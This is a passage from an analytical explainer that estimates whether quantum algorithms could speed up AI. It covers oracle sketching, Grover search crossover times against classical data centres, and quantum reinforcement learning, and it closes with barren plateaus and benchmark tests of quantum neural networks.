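The formula for the number of samples also gives a rough running time. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 queries with a total error of 0.1, and the quantum computer processes one sample every microsecond. With the formula's constants set to one, the algorithm needs 100,000 samples for every item in the data set, which takes about 0.1 seconds per item.

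| Items in the data set | Storage at one byte each | Samples needed | Quantum running time |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 10⁶ | 1 megabyte | 10¹¹ | 28 hours |
| 10⁹ | 1 gigabyte | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 years |
| 10¹² | 1 terabyte | 10¹⁷ | 3,200 years |

Buying a hard disk would avoid the 3,200-year wait. With constants included, the proven bound for the simplest type of query is about 20 times as large, which would raise the wait to more than 60,000 years. The time grows with Q², so making ten queries instead of a hundred would cut the time in the last row from 3,200 years to 32.

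Zhao and colleagues write that a classical computer with enough memory for the data has a comparable running time as N grows, and may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. Oracle sketching has a superpolynomial speedup only over the best known classical methods with too little memory to hold the data. They also point out that most of oracle sketching's rotations can happen in any order, so a quantum computer might do many at once. Cutting the running time from 3,200 years to one year would require doing 3,200 rotations at a time, and any extra qubits this needed would reduce the memory saving.

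The paper's first author wrote in Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine made from every atom in the observable universe, but added that this would need universe-scale data and processing time. A classical machine with about 10⁸⁰ memory cells can store any smaller data set, so the quantum computer would have to process at least 10⁸⁰ items to outperform it. At a microsecond per item, a single pass would take about 3 × 10⁶⁶ years.

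The more practical example in the same post is a particle collider. The Large Hadron Collider produces petabytes of data an hour, and physicists keep perhaps one event in 100,000 because they can't store the rest. This is the right sort of problem because any data not processed immediately is lost. But a machine that takes one sample per microsecond processes only 3.6 billion samples an hour. If each sample is one byte, that is about 1/280,000 of a petabyte, so the quantum computer would need to be much faster or work on data that had already been heavily filtered.

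### Criticism and follow-ups

The classical lower bounds apply to specially constructed problems, and film reviews may be much easier than those. Zhao and colleagues reply that their quantum algorithm works on every data set that meets its conditions, so an equally general classical algorithm must also handle the hard cases. That is a good answer for a theorem about general algorithms, but someone who wants to sort film reviews only needs a classical program that works on film reviews, and the theorem doesn't rule one out. The newsletter article *quantum advantage on classical data real progress real caveats* similarly argues that the method still has to beat practical shortcuts and run on actual hardware. AWM-Sketch and MISSION partly address the first requirement.

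The most detailed independent study concerns the second. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, found that current quantum computers generally can't run the method as designed. The qubits have to keep their state while the whole data stream is processed, and each new sample has to control a computation already under way. Most current machines instead accept a finished program, run it and return the results.

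Markidis therefore tried an offline version, in which an ordinary computer first collects the samples and compiles them into a quantum program. This loses the guaranteed memory advantage because the ordinary computer has to store the program. He tested the offline version in an ideal simulation with 32 artificial DNA sequences, made by mutating four parent sequences. The task was to match each sequence with another from the same parent, based on how often each four-letter fragment occurred.

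The sequences contained 16,288 overlapping fragments in total. With one query, the method matched 99% of the sequences correctly using a random sample of 8,192 fragments. Increasing the queries from two to eight with the same total number of samples made the error about 16 times larger, as expected from the Q² rule.

The programs were far too long for existing hardware, though. For a smaller, nine-qubit problem, the program for 1,024 samples had about 398,000 two-qubit gates, even after Markidis combined repeated rotations. At one failure per thousand gates, about 400 would fail. Each rotation took about a thousand two-qubit gates, so a microsecond per sample also looks optimistic. In theory, the number of gates per sample should grow only with log N, so better compilers could reduce it considerably.

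Theorists have extended the idea in several ways. *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) uses similar phase rotations when requests for answers arrive in the middle of the data, so the quantum computer can't choose when to make its queries and has to keep a prepared state ready. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) includes a method for sampling from the solution of a particular system of linear equations with about log N qubits, but the method needs roughly N³ samples. For a million unknowns, that is 10¹⁸ samples, or about 32,000 years at a microsecond each. None of this work includes a run of oracle sketching on quantum hardware.

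### Whether AI is short of this kind of memory

Zhao and colleagues motivate their work partly with the "memory wall", the fact that AI models have grown much faster than the memory of the chips that run them. AI companies do need a lot of memory, but not the kind that oracle sketching saves.

The text used to train a language model takes up fairly little space. Ten trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 40 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. Training a model with a trillion weights takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes, for the weights and the values used to update them. The 20,000 H100s in the previous section's example have about 1,600 terabytes of fast memory in total. Memory speed is the scarce resource, because the chips have to move the weights from memory to the processors repeatedly. An H100 reads about three million bytes in a microsecond, the time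 allowed above for one quantum sample.

With oracle sketching, AI developers would have to process far more samples to save storage they can easily afford. If the quantum computer repeatedly draws those samples from a stored collection of text, someone has already paid to store it. Markidis notes that any storage at the source is a separate part of the total cost. The memory saving is greatest when new data arrive continuously and nobody needs to keep them, so the method suits scientific instruments better than a fixed library of training text.

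The tasks are also much simpler than training a language model. The theorems cover models that use a single weighted sum, not multilayer networks such as transformers. The small classical file from the readout can't generate text. The first author wrote in Quantum Frontiers that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models.

The same post compares quantum AI today to machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on provable methods such as support vector machines because they lacked the computing power for large experiments. Researchers could well find better quantum methods once they can experiment freely on large fault-tolerant machines. But deep learning took off when fast graphics chips became cheap enough for ordinary research groups to try thousands of ideas, and they couldn't do that on a quantum computer that needs 28 hours to process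 a megabyte.

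## Work out when quantum search beats a data centre

Quantum search avoids most of the data problems in the last two sections, because the machine needs only a program that checks whether a candidate answer is right, and nobody has to load a trillion numbers into it. Quantum search suits almost any task where checking an answer is easier than finding one. But the speedup is only quadratic, so a search must be long for it to make up for the slow quantum steps, and we can calculate how long.

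### How Grover's algorithm works

*A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) describes searching a phone directory of N names in random order. A classical computer checks N/2 names on average to find the right one. Grover's algorithm needs about π/4 × √N queries, which is about 785,000 for a trillion names.

With eight candidates, one of them right, it works like this:

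1. The machine gives all eight candidates the same amplitude, 1/√8, or 0.354.
2. One query flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude, making it −0.354.
3. A fixed series of gates reflects every amplitude about the average, which is now 0.265. The wrong answers were slightly above the average, so they fall to 0.177. The right answer was far below it, so it rises to 0.884.
4. The machine repeats steps 2 and 3 the right number of times, and then the operator measures.

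| Queries | Amplitude of the right answer | Amplitude of each wrong answer | Chance of measuring the right answer |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33% |

The third query makes the result worse because each round turns the state by a fixed angle towards the right answer, and the third turn goes past it. Measuring the state partway through would destroy the amplitudes, so the operator has to work out in advance when to stop.

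The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) describes a generalisation called amplitude amplification. If a program finds a good answer with probability p, repeating it until it succeeds takes about 1/p runs. Gilles Brassard and colleagues proved that a quantum computer needs only about 1/√p, a theorem set out in *Robust Quantum Algorithms with ε-Biased Oracles*. A program that succeeds once in a million tries would therefore need roughly a thousand runs instead of a million. The quantum computer does this by alternating between flipping the sign of the good answers and running the program backwards and forwards.

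Amplitude amplification is more relevant to AI than plain Grover search, because AI systems rarely search at random. A trained model makes good guesses, and amplification could start from those. But the quantum computer itself has to run the whole program, including the model.

### Why search can't be faster than quadratic

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better than Grover's on a search without structure. The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, one on a list that contains a right answer and one on a list that doesn't. The algorithm works only if the two runs end in clearly different states.

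A query treats the two lists differently only at the right answer's position. That position is unknown, so the machine has to spread its amplitude over all N candidates, at about 1/√N each. Flipping one sign then moves the state by only 2/√N. After k queries, the two runs are about 2k/√N apart, and the chance of success is roughly the square of that, or 4k²/N. A classical search has a chance of k/N after k queries. The quantum chance grows with k² because each query adds to the distance between the runs, and the probability depends on the square of that distance. No algorithm can make the distance grow faster.

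Zalka's *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* shows that, for any number of queries up to about π/4 × √N, Grover's algorithm has the highest chance of success that quantum mechanics allows.

These proofs cover only black-box search, in which the algorithm learns about the problem only by running the check. Bennett and colleagues stressed that they hadn't ruled out a fast quantum algorithm that exploits the structure of a particular problem. But classical algorithms exploit structure too, and they can beat plain Grover search. In 3SAT, for example, the task is to set n yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For 100 variables, trying everything takes about 10³⁰ checks and Grover's algorithm takes about 10¹⁵. According to Aaronson's post *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, the best classical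 methods take about 1.3ⁿ steps, which is about 2.5 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables. Aaronson thinks a quantum computer could use the same classical tricks and still gain something on many hard problems, but not necessarily all.

### The crossover time

Suppose a quantum computer takes a time t_Q for each query and a classical processor takes t_C. The classical side is a data centre with P processors, which divide the candidates among themselves. Leaving out small constants, a search that takes M quantum queries takes M² classical ones, so

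quantum time = M × t_Q

classical time = M² × t_C / P.

The two are equal when M = t_Q × P / t_C. Multiplying by t_Q gives the crossover time:

t_Q² × P / t_C.

Slow quantum queries delay the point at which a quantum computer catches up, because each query takes longer and the computer needs more of them to get there. The results below assume one millisecond per quantum query and one microsecond per classical query.

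| Classical processors | Candidates searched at crossover | Quantum queries | Crossover time |
| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 1 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁷ | 2.8 hours |
| 100 million | 10²² | 10¹¹ | 3.2 years |

An H100 has nearly 17,000 small cores, so about 6,000 H100s are enough to supply a hundred million processors. The pretraining run described earlier used 20,000 H100s.

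At the crossover time, the quantum computer only ties with the data centre. It becomes ten times faster than the 100 million processors only when the search is so large that it takes 32 years on the quantum computer and 320 years in the data centre.

### Splitting the search among quantum computers

Splitting a search across 10,000 classical processors makes it 10,000 times faster, but splitting a quantum search across 10,000 quantum computers makes it only 100 times faster. Each quantum computer searches a 10,000th of the list, and its search time is proportional to the square root of the number of items it searches. The chance that Grover's algorithm succeeds grows with the square of the length of an unbroken run, so cutting one long run into many short ones loses much of the speedup. Zalka proved that no other way of dividing the work is better, even if the quantum computers share entangled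 states.

This makes deadlines hard to meet. In the table, one quantum computer takes 3.2 years to search 10²² candidates. To finish in a day, it would have to run about 1,160 times faster. A data centre could get that speedup with 1,160 times as many processors, but quantum search would need about 1.3 million quantum computers.

Extra quantum computers still shorten the crossover time, because P in the formula becomes the number of classical processors per quantum computer. With 10,000 quantum computers and 100 million classical processors, the crossover time is again 2.8 hours.

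Because Grover's algorithm is already optimal, the only way to go faster is to ask an easier question, such as which block of the list contains the answer. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) studies these partial searches and their use in parallel.

### Estimates for error-corrected machines

A millisecond per query is generous to the quantum computer. The most widely used estimate comes from a Google team that included Hartmut Neven, who proposed the doubly exponential law described earlier. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates how long a Toffoli gate takes on a superconducting machine that uses the surface code. The gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and programmers build ordinary logic from it. Each Toffoli gate uses up a state that the machine has to distil from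 noisier ones. If one physical gate in a thousand fails and each round of error correction takes a microsecond, a Toffoli gate takes about 170 microseconds, compared with a third of a nanosecond for one clock cycle of a 3 GHz processor.

The comparison covers two kinds of query. One is a bare minimum of 100 Toffoli gates, which takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on one classical core. The other is a step of simulated annealing, a common optimisation method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that improve the solution. For a standard test problem with 512 variables, a step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on the classical core. With a quadratic speedup, the crossover times are as follows.

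| Classical cores | Query of 100 Toffoli gates | Simulated annealing |
| :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 1 | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| 1,000 | 100 days | 880 years |
| 1,000,000 | 280 years | 880,000 years |

Babbush and colleagues expected an error-corrected quantum computer to need thousands of ordinary cores to work out which errors have occurred. Those cores could run the search instead, so the classical search might need no extra hardware. They also estimated that trapped-ion gates are about 100 times slower, which by the formula would make the crossover come 10,000 times later for trapped-ion computers.

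Faster gates would help a lot, because the crossover time is proportional to the square of the gate time. Against 1,000 cores, making gates 100 times faster cuts the annealing crossover from 880 years to 32 days, and making them 1,000 times faster cuts it to 7.7 hours. Some improvement is realistic. In 2024 Craig Gidney, Noah Shutty and Cody Jones of Google proposed a way to prepare the special states that needs far fewer resources, so a machine could prepare more of them at once. But Babbush and colleagues thought a thousandfold gain would probably take a significant breakthrough. Against 100 million cores, even a thousandfold gain would leave the annealing crossover at about 88 years.

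*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) assumes a much better quantum computer, with 10,000 logical qubits, 10-microsecond gates that can all run at once, and direct connections between every pair of qubits, which no known error-correction scheme provides without a large slowdown. The paper compares it with a single classical chip the size of an Nvidia A100, an older GPU. The quantum computer would still do only about 10,500 16-bit multiplications a second, because each multiplier needs about 470 logical qubits, most of them to prepare special states. The A100 does 195 trillion a second, and a chip of the same size built only for this task would do 550 trillion.

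Hoefler and colleagues also calculated how much work each query could contain if the quantum computer had to overtake a classical one within a million seconds, or 11.6 days. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is a fifth of a multiplication. If each query contains one whole multiplication, the crossover takes about two months. A query that uses only simple logic on single bits can have at most 68 operations, which they considered too few for any non-trivial application. All three then worked at Microsoft, which, like Google, is trying to build quantum computers, so neither estimate comes from people with a reason to play the technology down.

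Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have not improved the case for quadratic speedups. Gundlach and colleagues compared costs instead of times. With their 10¹³-fold price gap, a quadratic speedup pays only if the classical search needs more than 10²⁶ operations, somewhat more than the pretraining run used. At that size, the search would cost about $100 million on either machine, and the quantum computer would take about two years at the speed they assumed, far longer than the month they allowed for machine-learning tasks.

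*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop, concluded that the basic operations of current quantum technology are unlikely to become faster than classical ones, so any advantage has to come from using fewer operations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) is more hopeful about optimisation, which it lists among the uses that might become practical with 10⁹ to 10¹² quantum operations. The example of a 100-gate query against 1,000 cores falls within this range, at about 5 × 10¹⁰ gates, but the annealing example needs more than 10¹⁴. At 170 microseconds each, 10¹² gates run one after another would take more than five years.

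### AI tasks that resemble search

Developers often search for good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers that they fix before training begins. Searching for a better network architecture is similar. With 10,000 combinations to try, Grover's algorithm needs about 79 queries, but each query involves training a model and checking its score. A small training experiment of 10¹⁸ multiplications takes an A100 GPU about an hour and a half, but would take Hoefler and colleagues' quantum computer three million years. Ten thousand A100s could try every combination in the same time it takes one to run a single experiment.

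Checking a plan takes less computation. An agent with ten options at each move has 10¹⁰ possible ten-move plans and 10²⁰ twenty-move plans. Grover's algorithm needs only about the square root of the number of queries a classical search needs, so the agent can look twice as far ahead with the same number of queries. Chess programs have had a similar gain for decades from alpha-beta pruning, a classical method that skips lines of play a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, it examines only about the square root of the number of positions a full search would.

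Proof search fits best because a computer can check a formal proof and the number of possible proofs is enormous. But checking a proof takes far more than 68 logical operations. Good theorem provers also use neural networks to suggest the next step, and amplitude amplification would have to run the network inside every query. A trillion-parameter model needs about 10¹⁵ multiplications to write a 1,000-token proof, which would take about 3,000 years on the same quantum computer.

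### The photonic learning experiment

Reinforcement learning is partly a search for actions that earn rewards. The trapped-ion experiment in *Speeding-up the decision making of a learning agent* (2017) made each decision faster. Grabowska and Gunia pointed out that this doesn't reduce the number of tries an agent needs. An experiment by Saggio, Asenbeck and colleagues did reduce the number of tries (*Experimental quantum speed-up in reinforcement learning agents*, 2021).

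The experiment used a chip about five millimetres long that steers single photons through 26 channels. Part of the chip acted as the agent and part as its environment. The agent started with a 1% chance of choosing a rewarded sequence of actions. In a quantum try, the agent sent all the sequences to the environment in superposition, the environment flipped the sign of the rewarded ones, and the agent reflected the amplitudes as in Grover's algorithm. One round of this raises a 1% chance to 8.8%.

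A quantum try doesn't reveal whether the agent won, so the agent needs a second, ordinary try to find out. Two ordinary tries would have had only about a 2% chance of winning, so the quantum method still wins more often. Each win made the agent more likely to choose the winning sequence again. Once its chance of choosing that sequence reached 39.6%, the agent switched to ordinary tries, because above that level a quantum try followed by an ordinary one wins less often than two ordinary tries.

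On average, the agents took 100 tries to reach a 37% chance of winning, compared with 270 for purely classical agents, a reduction of 63%. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) likewise describes the speedup as one in the number of tries. Saggio and colleagues did not measure whether the agents learned in less time. They counted the second, ordinary tries in the total but did not run them in the experiment, relying on the chip's accuracy to infer the results. A single Grover round gives only a constant improvement, and a quadratic speedup needs more consecutive rounds as the task gets harder.

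The environment has to be a quantum system too. A robot arm can't make a hundred movements in superposition, because the surrounding air would destroy the interference almost instantly. A simulated environment could work. So could the reinforcement learning used for language models, where a program scores the answers, but each query would again include writing an answer with the model.

### Extra computing power

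Sevilla and Moreno (2019) argued in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that quantum search, if it became fast enough, would change only how much computing AI gets, not how AI works. Computer scientists usually start by stating a problem precisely, then find a solution in theory, then an inefficient program and finally a practical one. Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case where quantum computing had helped with the first stage. It had only sped up solutions to problems already stated precisely. They concluded that researchers can treat a quantum computer as a black box that makes some programs faster, and that it is unlikely to lead to new theoretical insights about AI.

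The article calls itself exploratory, focuses mainly on AI safety research, and applies the point to AI capabilities only in a side note. It also suggests that extra computing power could matter by making practical some methods that people had dismissed as too inefficient, such as finding a design by brute-force search instead of working it out from principles. The resulting AI might be harder to understand.

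The crossover formula measures this extra computing power. If a quantum query takes a millisecond and a classical one takes a microsecond, a quantum computer does the work of as many classical processors as the number of seconds it runs. It replaces 86,400 processors, or about five H100s, in a day-long search, and 2.6 million processors, or about 150 H100s, in a month-long search. A company that wanted this much computing power could buy the H100s today and use them for training as well as search.

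Faster hardware helps quantum search more than classical search. In a 2014 online discussion of superintelligence, one participant pointed out that doubling a classical computer's speed doubles the size of the search it can complete in a given time, while doubling a quantum computer's speed quadruples it. He expected quantum computers to overtake classical ones eventually and to allow searches 10 to 20 orders of magnitude larger before reaching physical limits. The lower figure is plausible if quantum queries ever become as fast as classical ones. At a nanosecond per query, a quantum computer could complete a search 10¹⁰ times larger than a single classical processor could in ten seconds, but such queries would be a million times faster than the millisecond assumed above. The participant also expected quantum computers to take the lead long after progress in ordinary chips had slowed, so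 this is a poor argument for an earlier superintelligence.

### Speedups larger than quadratic

The result changes dramatically if the speedup is larger. When M quantum queries replace Mᵈ classical ones, the crossover time becomes

t_Q × (t_Q × P / t_C)^(1/(d−1)).

For a quartic speedup, d is 4, so we take the cube root of the factor in brackets. Against 100 million processors, the crossover time in the first example falls from 3.2 years to less than five seconds. For simulated annealing against a million cores, Babbush and colleagues calculated crossover times of 880,000 years with a quadratic speedup, 40 days with a cubic one and 4.9 hours with a quartic one, although they didn't expect annealing to have a quartic speedup.

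Hoefler and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated how many operations each query can contain if the quantum computer has to win within 11.6 days.

| Type of operation | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 16-bit multiplication | 0.2 | 45,800 | 2.8 million |
| 32-bit multiplication | 0.003 | 1,630 | 130,000 |
| Logic on single bits | 68 | 12.5 million | 712 million |

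A few million multiplications are enough to run a very small neural network, and 712 million logical operations could check many formal proofs. A quartic speedup for proof search would therefore be useful even on a slow machine, but it wouldn't help with queries that involve training a model or running a large one.

Few problems are known to have speedups this large. Babbush and colleagues' main example was an algorithm by Matthew Hastings for finding a faint pattern hidden in a large, noisy, multidimensional table of numbers. They also mentioned some artificial problems that theorists had built to show such speedups. Hoefler and colleagues cited a proof by Aaronson and others that black-box speedups can't exceed quartic unless the problem has some structure to exploit. For plain search, the limit is quadratic. To get a quartic speedup for proof search, someone would have to find a structure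 in proofs that helps a quantum computer much more than a classical theorem prover.

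## Check whether quantum neural networks learn better

Every quantum algorithm in the previous sections needed someone to find a structure that makes the wrong answers cancel, and people have found few of these. Image recognition once posed a similar problem, because nobody could write down rules for recognising a cat. Deep learning solved it by letting a training process adjust millions of numbers until the program worked. A quantum neural network is a quantum circuit whose settings are adjusted by training in the same way. If this worked as well as deep learning, the shortage of quantum algorithms would matter much less, and quantum models might learn patterns that classical ones miss.

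### A circuit with adjustable gates

Training a quantum neural network is a loop with four steps:

1. The quantum computer encodes the data, usually by rotating each qubit through an angle set by one of the input numbers.
2. It applies more gates, some of which rotate qubits through adjustable angles. These angles are the model's weights.
3. It measures the qubits and repeats the run many times, because the model's output is an average and each run gives only 0s and 1s.
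4. A classical computer compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the angles.

The smallest quantum neural network has one qubit, one input x and one weight θ. A quantum computer rotates the qubit by x and then by θ, and measures it. A result of 0 scores +1, and a result of 1 scores −1. The average score is cos(x + θ), and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 runs.

To improve θ, the classical computer needs the slope of the output with respect to θ. It can calculate this by running the circuit with θ a quarter-turn higher and again with θ a quarter-turn lower, subtracting the second output from the first, and halving the result. This gives −sin(x + θ), the exact slope.

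But every weight needs its own pair of measurements. Ordinary networks avoid this with backpropagation, the backward pass mentioned earlier, which reuses saved intermediate results to find all the slopes at once, using about twice the computation needed to run the network. A quantum computer can't save its intermediate states, because it can't copy them, and measuring them destroys them.

In *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse*, Abbas, King and colleagues (2023) calculated how long it takes to find one set of slopes for a model with M weights. Both the number of measurements and the length of the circuit grow with M, so the time grows as M². They estimated that one set could take up to a day for a model with fewer than 10,000 weights. If the time kept growing as M², a model with a trillion weights would take about 27 trillion years.

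One shortcut changes all the weights randomly at once, which needs only two measurements of the output. But the estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows, so it needs more runs or smaller training steps. Abbas and colleagues also designed a method that measures several copies of a state gently enough to preserve most of the information. The number of quantum operations then grows only slightly faster than M. But a classical computer has to store a description of the quantum state, which generally grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

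### Barren plateaus

Even with an efficient way to measure slopes, the slopes may be too small to detect. *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean, Boixo and colleagues, 2018) showed that in a wide class of circuits that start with random weights, the slope averages zero and its typical size shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits.

The problem arises because a sufficiently random circuit spreads the state over all 2ⁿ amplitudes, so many that their contributions to the output almost completely cancel. Turning one gate slightly gives another random-looking state with nearly the same output, which provides almost no information about which way to adjust the gate during training.

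The review *Quantum-enhanced generative artificial intelligence* reports that the variance of the slope is proportional to 2⁻ⁿ for n qubits. For 50 qubits, the typical slope is the square root of this, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Averaging R runs leaves a random error of about 1/√R, so the machine needs about 2⁵⁰ runs to reduce the error to the size of the slope. The times below assume one microsecond per run.

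| Qubits | Runs needed | Time |
| :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |

These times are for one weight in one training step. With far fewer runs, the noise hides the slope and the weights change at random.

Slopes in classical networks can also shrink exponentially as the number of layers grows. But a classical computer can calculate a slope of 10⁻⁸ almost as easily as a slope of 0.1, and better starting weights and network designs have largely solved the problem. According to *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026), training a quantum network with methods that use curvature or methods that use no slopes still fails, because the landscape is just as flat.

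Choosing a different measurement can prevent barren plateaus in circuits with few layers. The 2021 paper *Cost function dependent barren plateaus in shallow parametrized quantum circuits* proved that the slopes in these circuits shrink exponentially as qubits are added if the output depends on all the qubits together, but only polynomially if the output is a sum of measurements on a few qubits each. Researchers have also avoided barren plateaus by building symmetries into the circuit or starting with very small rotations.

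### Trainable circuits are often easy to simulate

Avoiding barren plateaus may remove the reason to use a quantum computer, as Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argued in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 qubits in a row and four layers of gates, each gate acting on a neighbouring pair, and the output is a measurement of one qubit. Influence spreads only a short way in each layer, so at most eight qubits can affect the result. We can therefore delete every gate that can't affect the measured qubit, and the output will stay the same. Eight qubits have 256 amplitudes, which a laptop can easily track.

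The argument also applies to less obvious cases. A quantum network's output depends on how well the starting state lines up with the measurement, once we trace the measurement back through the circuit. Both are arrows in a space with 4ⁿ dimensions, where n is the number of qubits. Two random arrows in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, which makes the output nearly constant and produces a barren plateau. A trainable circuit avoids this by keeping the relevant part of the calculation in a much smaller space. If we know which space that is, a classical computer can do the calculation there.

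Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven families of circuits proven to avoid barren plateaus, and found a small space of this kind in all of them. They could often use the proof to locate it. If the starting state is complicated, a quantum computer may have to measure it first, but a classical computer can then do the rest of the training alone.

This pattern appears across known designs, but it isn't a theorem about all possible ones. Cerezo and colleagues constructed an exception based on cryptography, though they called it highly contrived. They also left open whether a well-chosen starting point could lead training through a region that classical computers can't simulate. In some of the eleven families, their simulations work for most random settings of the weights but might fail as training moves the weights away from those settings. Their argument doesn't cover quantum Boltzmann machines,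 which learn by adjusting the energies of a quantum system. A classical simulation can also be efficient in theory but take too much computation to be practical, so a smaller quantum advantage remains possible.

In a 2024 reply, Elies Gil-Fuster and colleagues described ways to build quantum models that are trainable and have no efficient classical replacement, under standard assumptions. They didn't claim the models were useful. Together with the cryptographic example, their work shows that a quantum model can be trainable and have an advantage over classical ones, but this hasn't yet been shown for a model with a practical use.

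### What happens in fair tests

Theoretical predictions may be too pessimistic about quantum neural networks, as they were about classical ones, so tests on data matter. Published tests seem to favor quantum models. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld found 55 relevant papers on quantum machine learning with a form of the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% reported that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported that it didn't.

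Researchers can produce such a record without cheating. Suppose quantum models score 0.55 on average and classical ones 0.65. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best, but don't select their classical model this way, the published quantum average is 0.74.

*Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) therefore compared the two directly. It tested 12 influential quantum models, chosen partly at random, on 160 small datasets built from six kinds of task, such as telling two handwritten digits apart. The classical models were a simple neural network, a support vector machine and a convolutional network, all standard versions rather than the best available. The researchers tuned the settings of both the quantum and classical models. All three researchers worked at Xanadu, a quantum computing company, so they had no commercial reason to want the quantum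 models to do poorly.

The standard classical model performed best in each of the three groups compared. The best quantum neural network was a hybrid with classical layers before and after the quantum circuit, and its results closely followed those of the ordinary network. Nearly all the quantum models did badly on the simplest task, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes. This is probably because the models use rotations, which repeat after a full turn, so they tend to draw wavy boundaries.

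Bowles and colleagues then removed the entangling gates, which makes a circuit easy to simulate because each qubit evolves separately. Most models did as well as before or better. A quantum Boltzmann machine and a model that feeds in the data repeatedly between layers did worse, though removing the gates might have hurt them for reasons unrelated to entanglement. The other models probably didn't rely on quantum effects to learn.

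These tests used simulated circuits of at most 18 qubits, so they can't rule out an advantage at sizes that classical computers can't simulate. Deep learning also looked unimpressive on small problems. But the quantum models didn't catch up as the tasks got harder or the inputs got longer, so the results give no reason to expect an advantage at larger sizes.

Newer benchmarks had similar results. In *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues compared seven quantum models with classical counterparts and found no overall gain in accuracy, training time or the stability of reinforcement learning, although they thought quantum models showed promise for filtering noise and avoiding false alarms. *Variational Quantum Circuits in Offline Contextual Bandit Problems* (2025) tested models on choosing actions from recorded data. The best quantum model had about 10% more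 error than the best classical one and took much longer to train.

*Matched but Not Better* by Siraj B, Habib and Ruban S (2026), the most careful recent comparison, tests quantum and classical models on six medical datasets. Every model received the same four numbers per patient. A model's score was the chance that it ranked a random patient with a condition above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. One quantum model measures the similarity between two patients by how much their encoded quantum states overlap. On average, it scored 0.006 below the same method with a standard classical measure of similarity, a difference too small to matter. No quantum model was significantly better than any classical one. Again, removing entanglement made no difference.

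Siraj B and colleagues simulated four qubits in the main comparison and at most twelve in an extra test on two of the datasets, so this too is a test of small models. The most useful finding may be that the setup can easily change the result. With one badly chosen setting, the quantum model scored between 0.48 and 0.59, close to guessing. Under realistic measurement, with gate noise and 1,024 runs for each pair of patients, the score fell by 0.054, mostly because of the limited number of runs.

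Researchers still have no agreed test for settling such disputes. The review *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026) points out that they use different baselines, datasets and measures of success, including training time and the number of gates or weights. A quantum model can therefore do well on one measure but still be useless overall.

### Tasks that favour quantum models

Quantum models do have proven advantages on tasks built for the purpose. One of the best-known examples, by Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme, hides a simple pattern behind a calculation related to factoring. Here is a tiny version. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11:

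2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1.

If the first five numbers are labeled "+" and the last five "−", the rule is obvious in this order. But from 1 to 10 the labels run − + − + + − − + − +, which looks random. When the numbers have hundreds of digits, no known classical method can efficiently predict the labels much better than guessing. A quantum computer can use Shor's algorithm to put the numbers back in order and then learn the rule easily. This proves that quantum learning can be exponentially better, if the calculation is as hard for classical computers as cryptographers believe. The proof is little evidence that quantum computers would learn better from images or text, which aren't scrambled in this way.

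Data that starts out as quantum states is a more natural fit for quantum learning. Suppose physicists have many copies of an unknown 30-qubit state and want to estimate all the standard properties they could measure on it, to within 0.1. By the formulas in Abbas and colleagues' paper, with constants set to one, they need at least about 10¹¹ copies if they measure them one at a time, but only about 600,000 if they store copies in a quantum memory and measure them two at a time. This advantage doesn't rely on unproven assumptions, and physicists have demonstrated it in experiments. It could be useful for quantum sensors and physics experiments, but the text, images and computer code used to train today's AI models aren't quantum states.

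Google's work on generative models comes closer to ordinary AI, because the model learns from classical data and produces more of it. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) describes quantum models that a classical computer can train efficiently but that need a quantum computer to generate output. This fits the argument of Cerezo and colleagues, who had suggested training on a classical computer and sampling on a quantum one as a promising direction.

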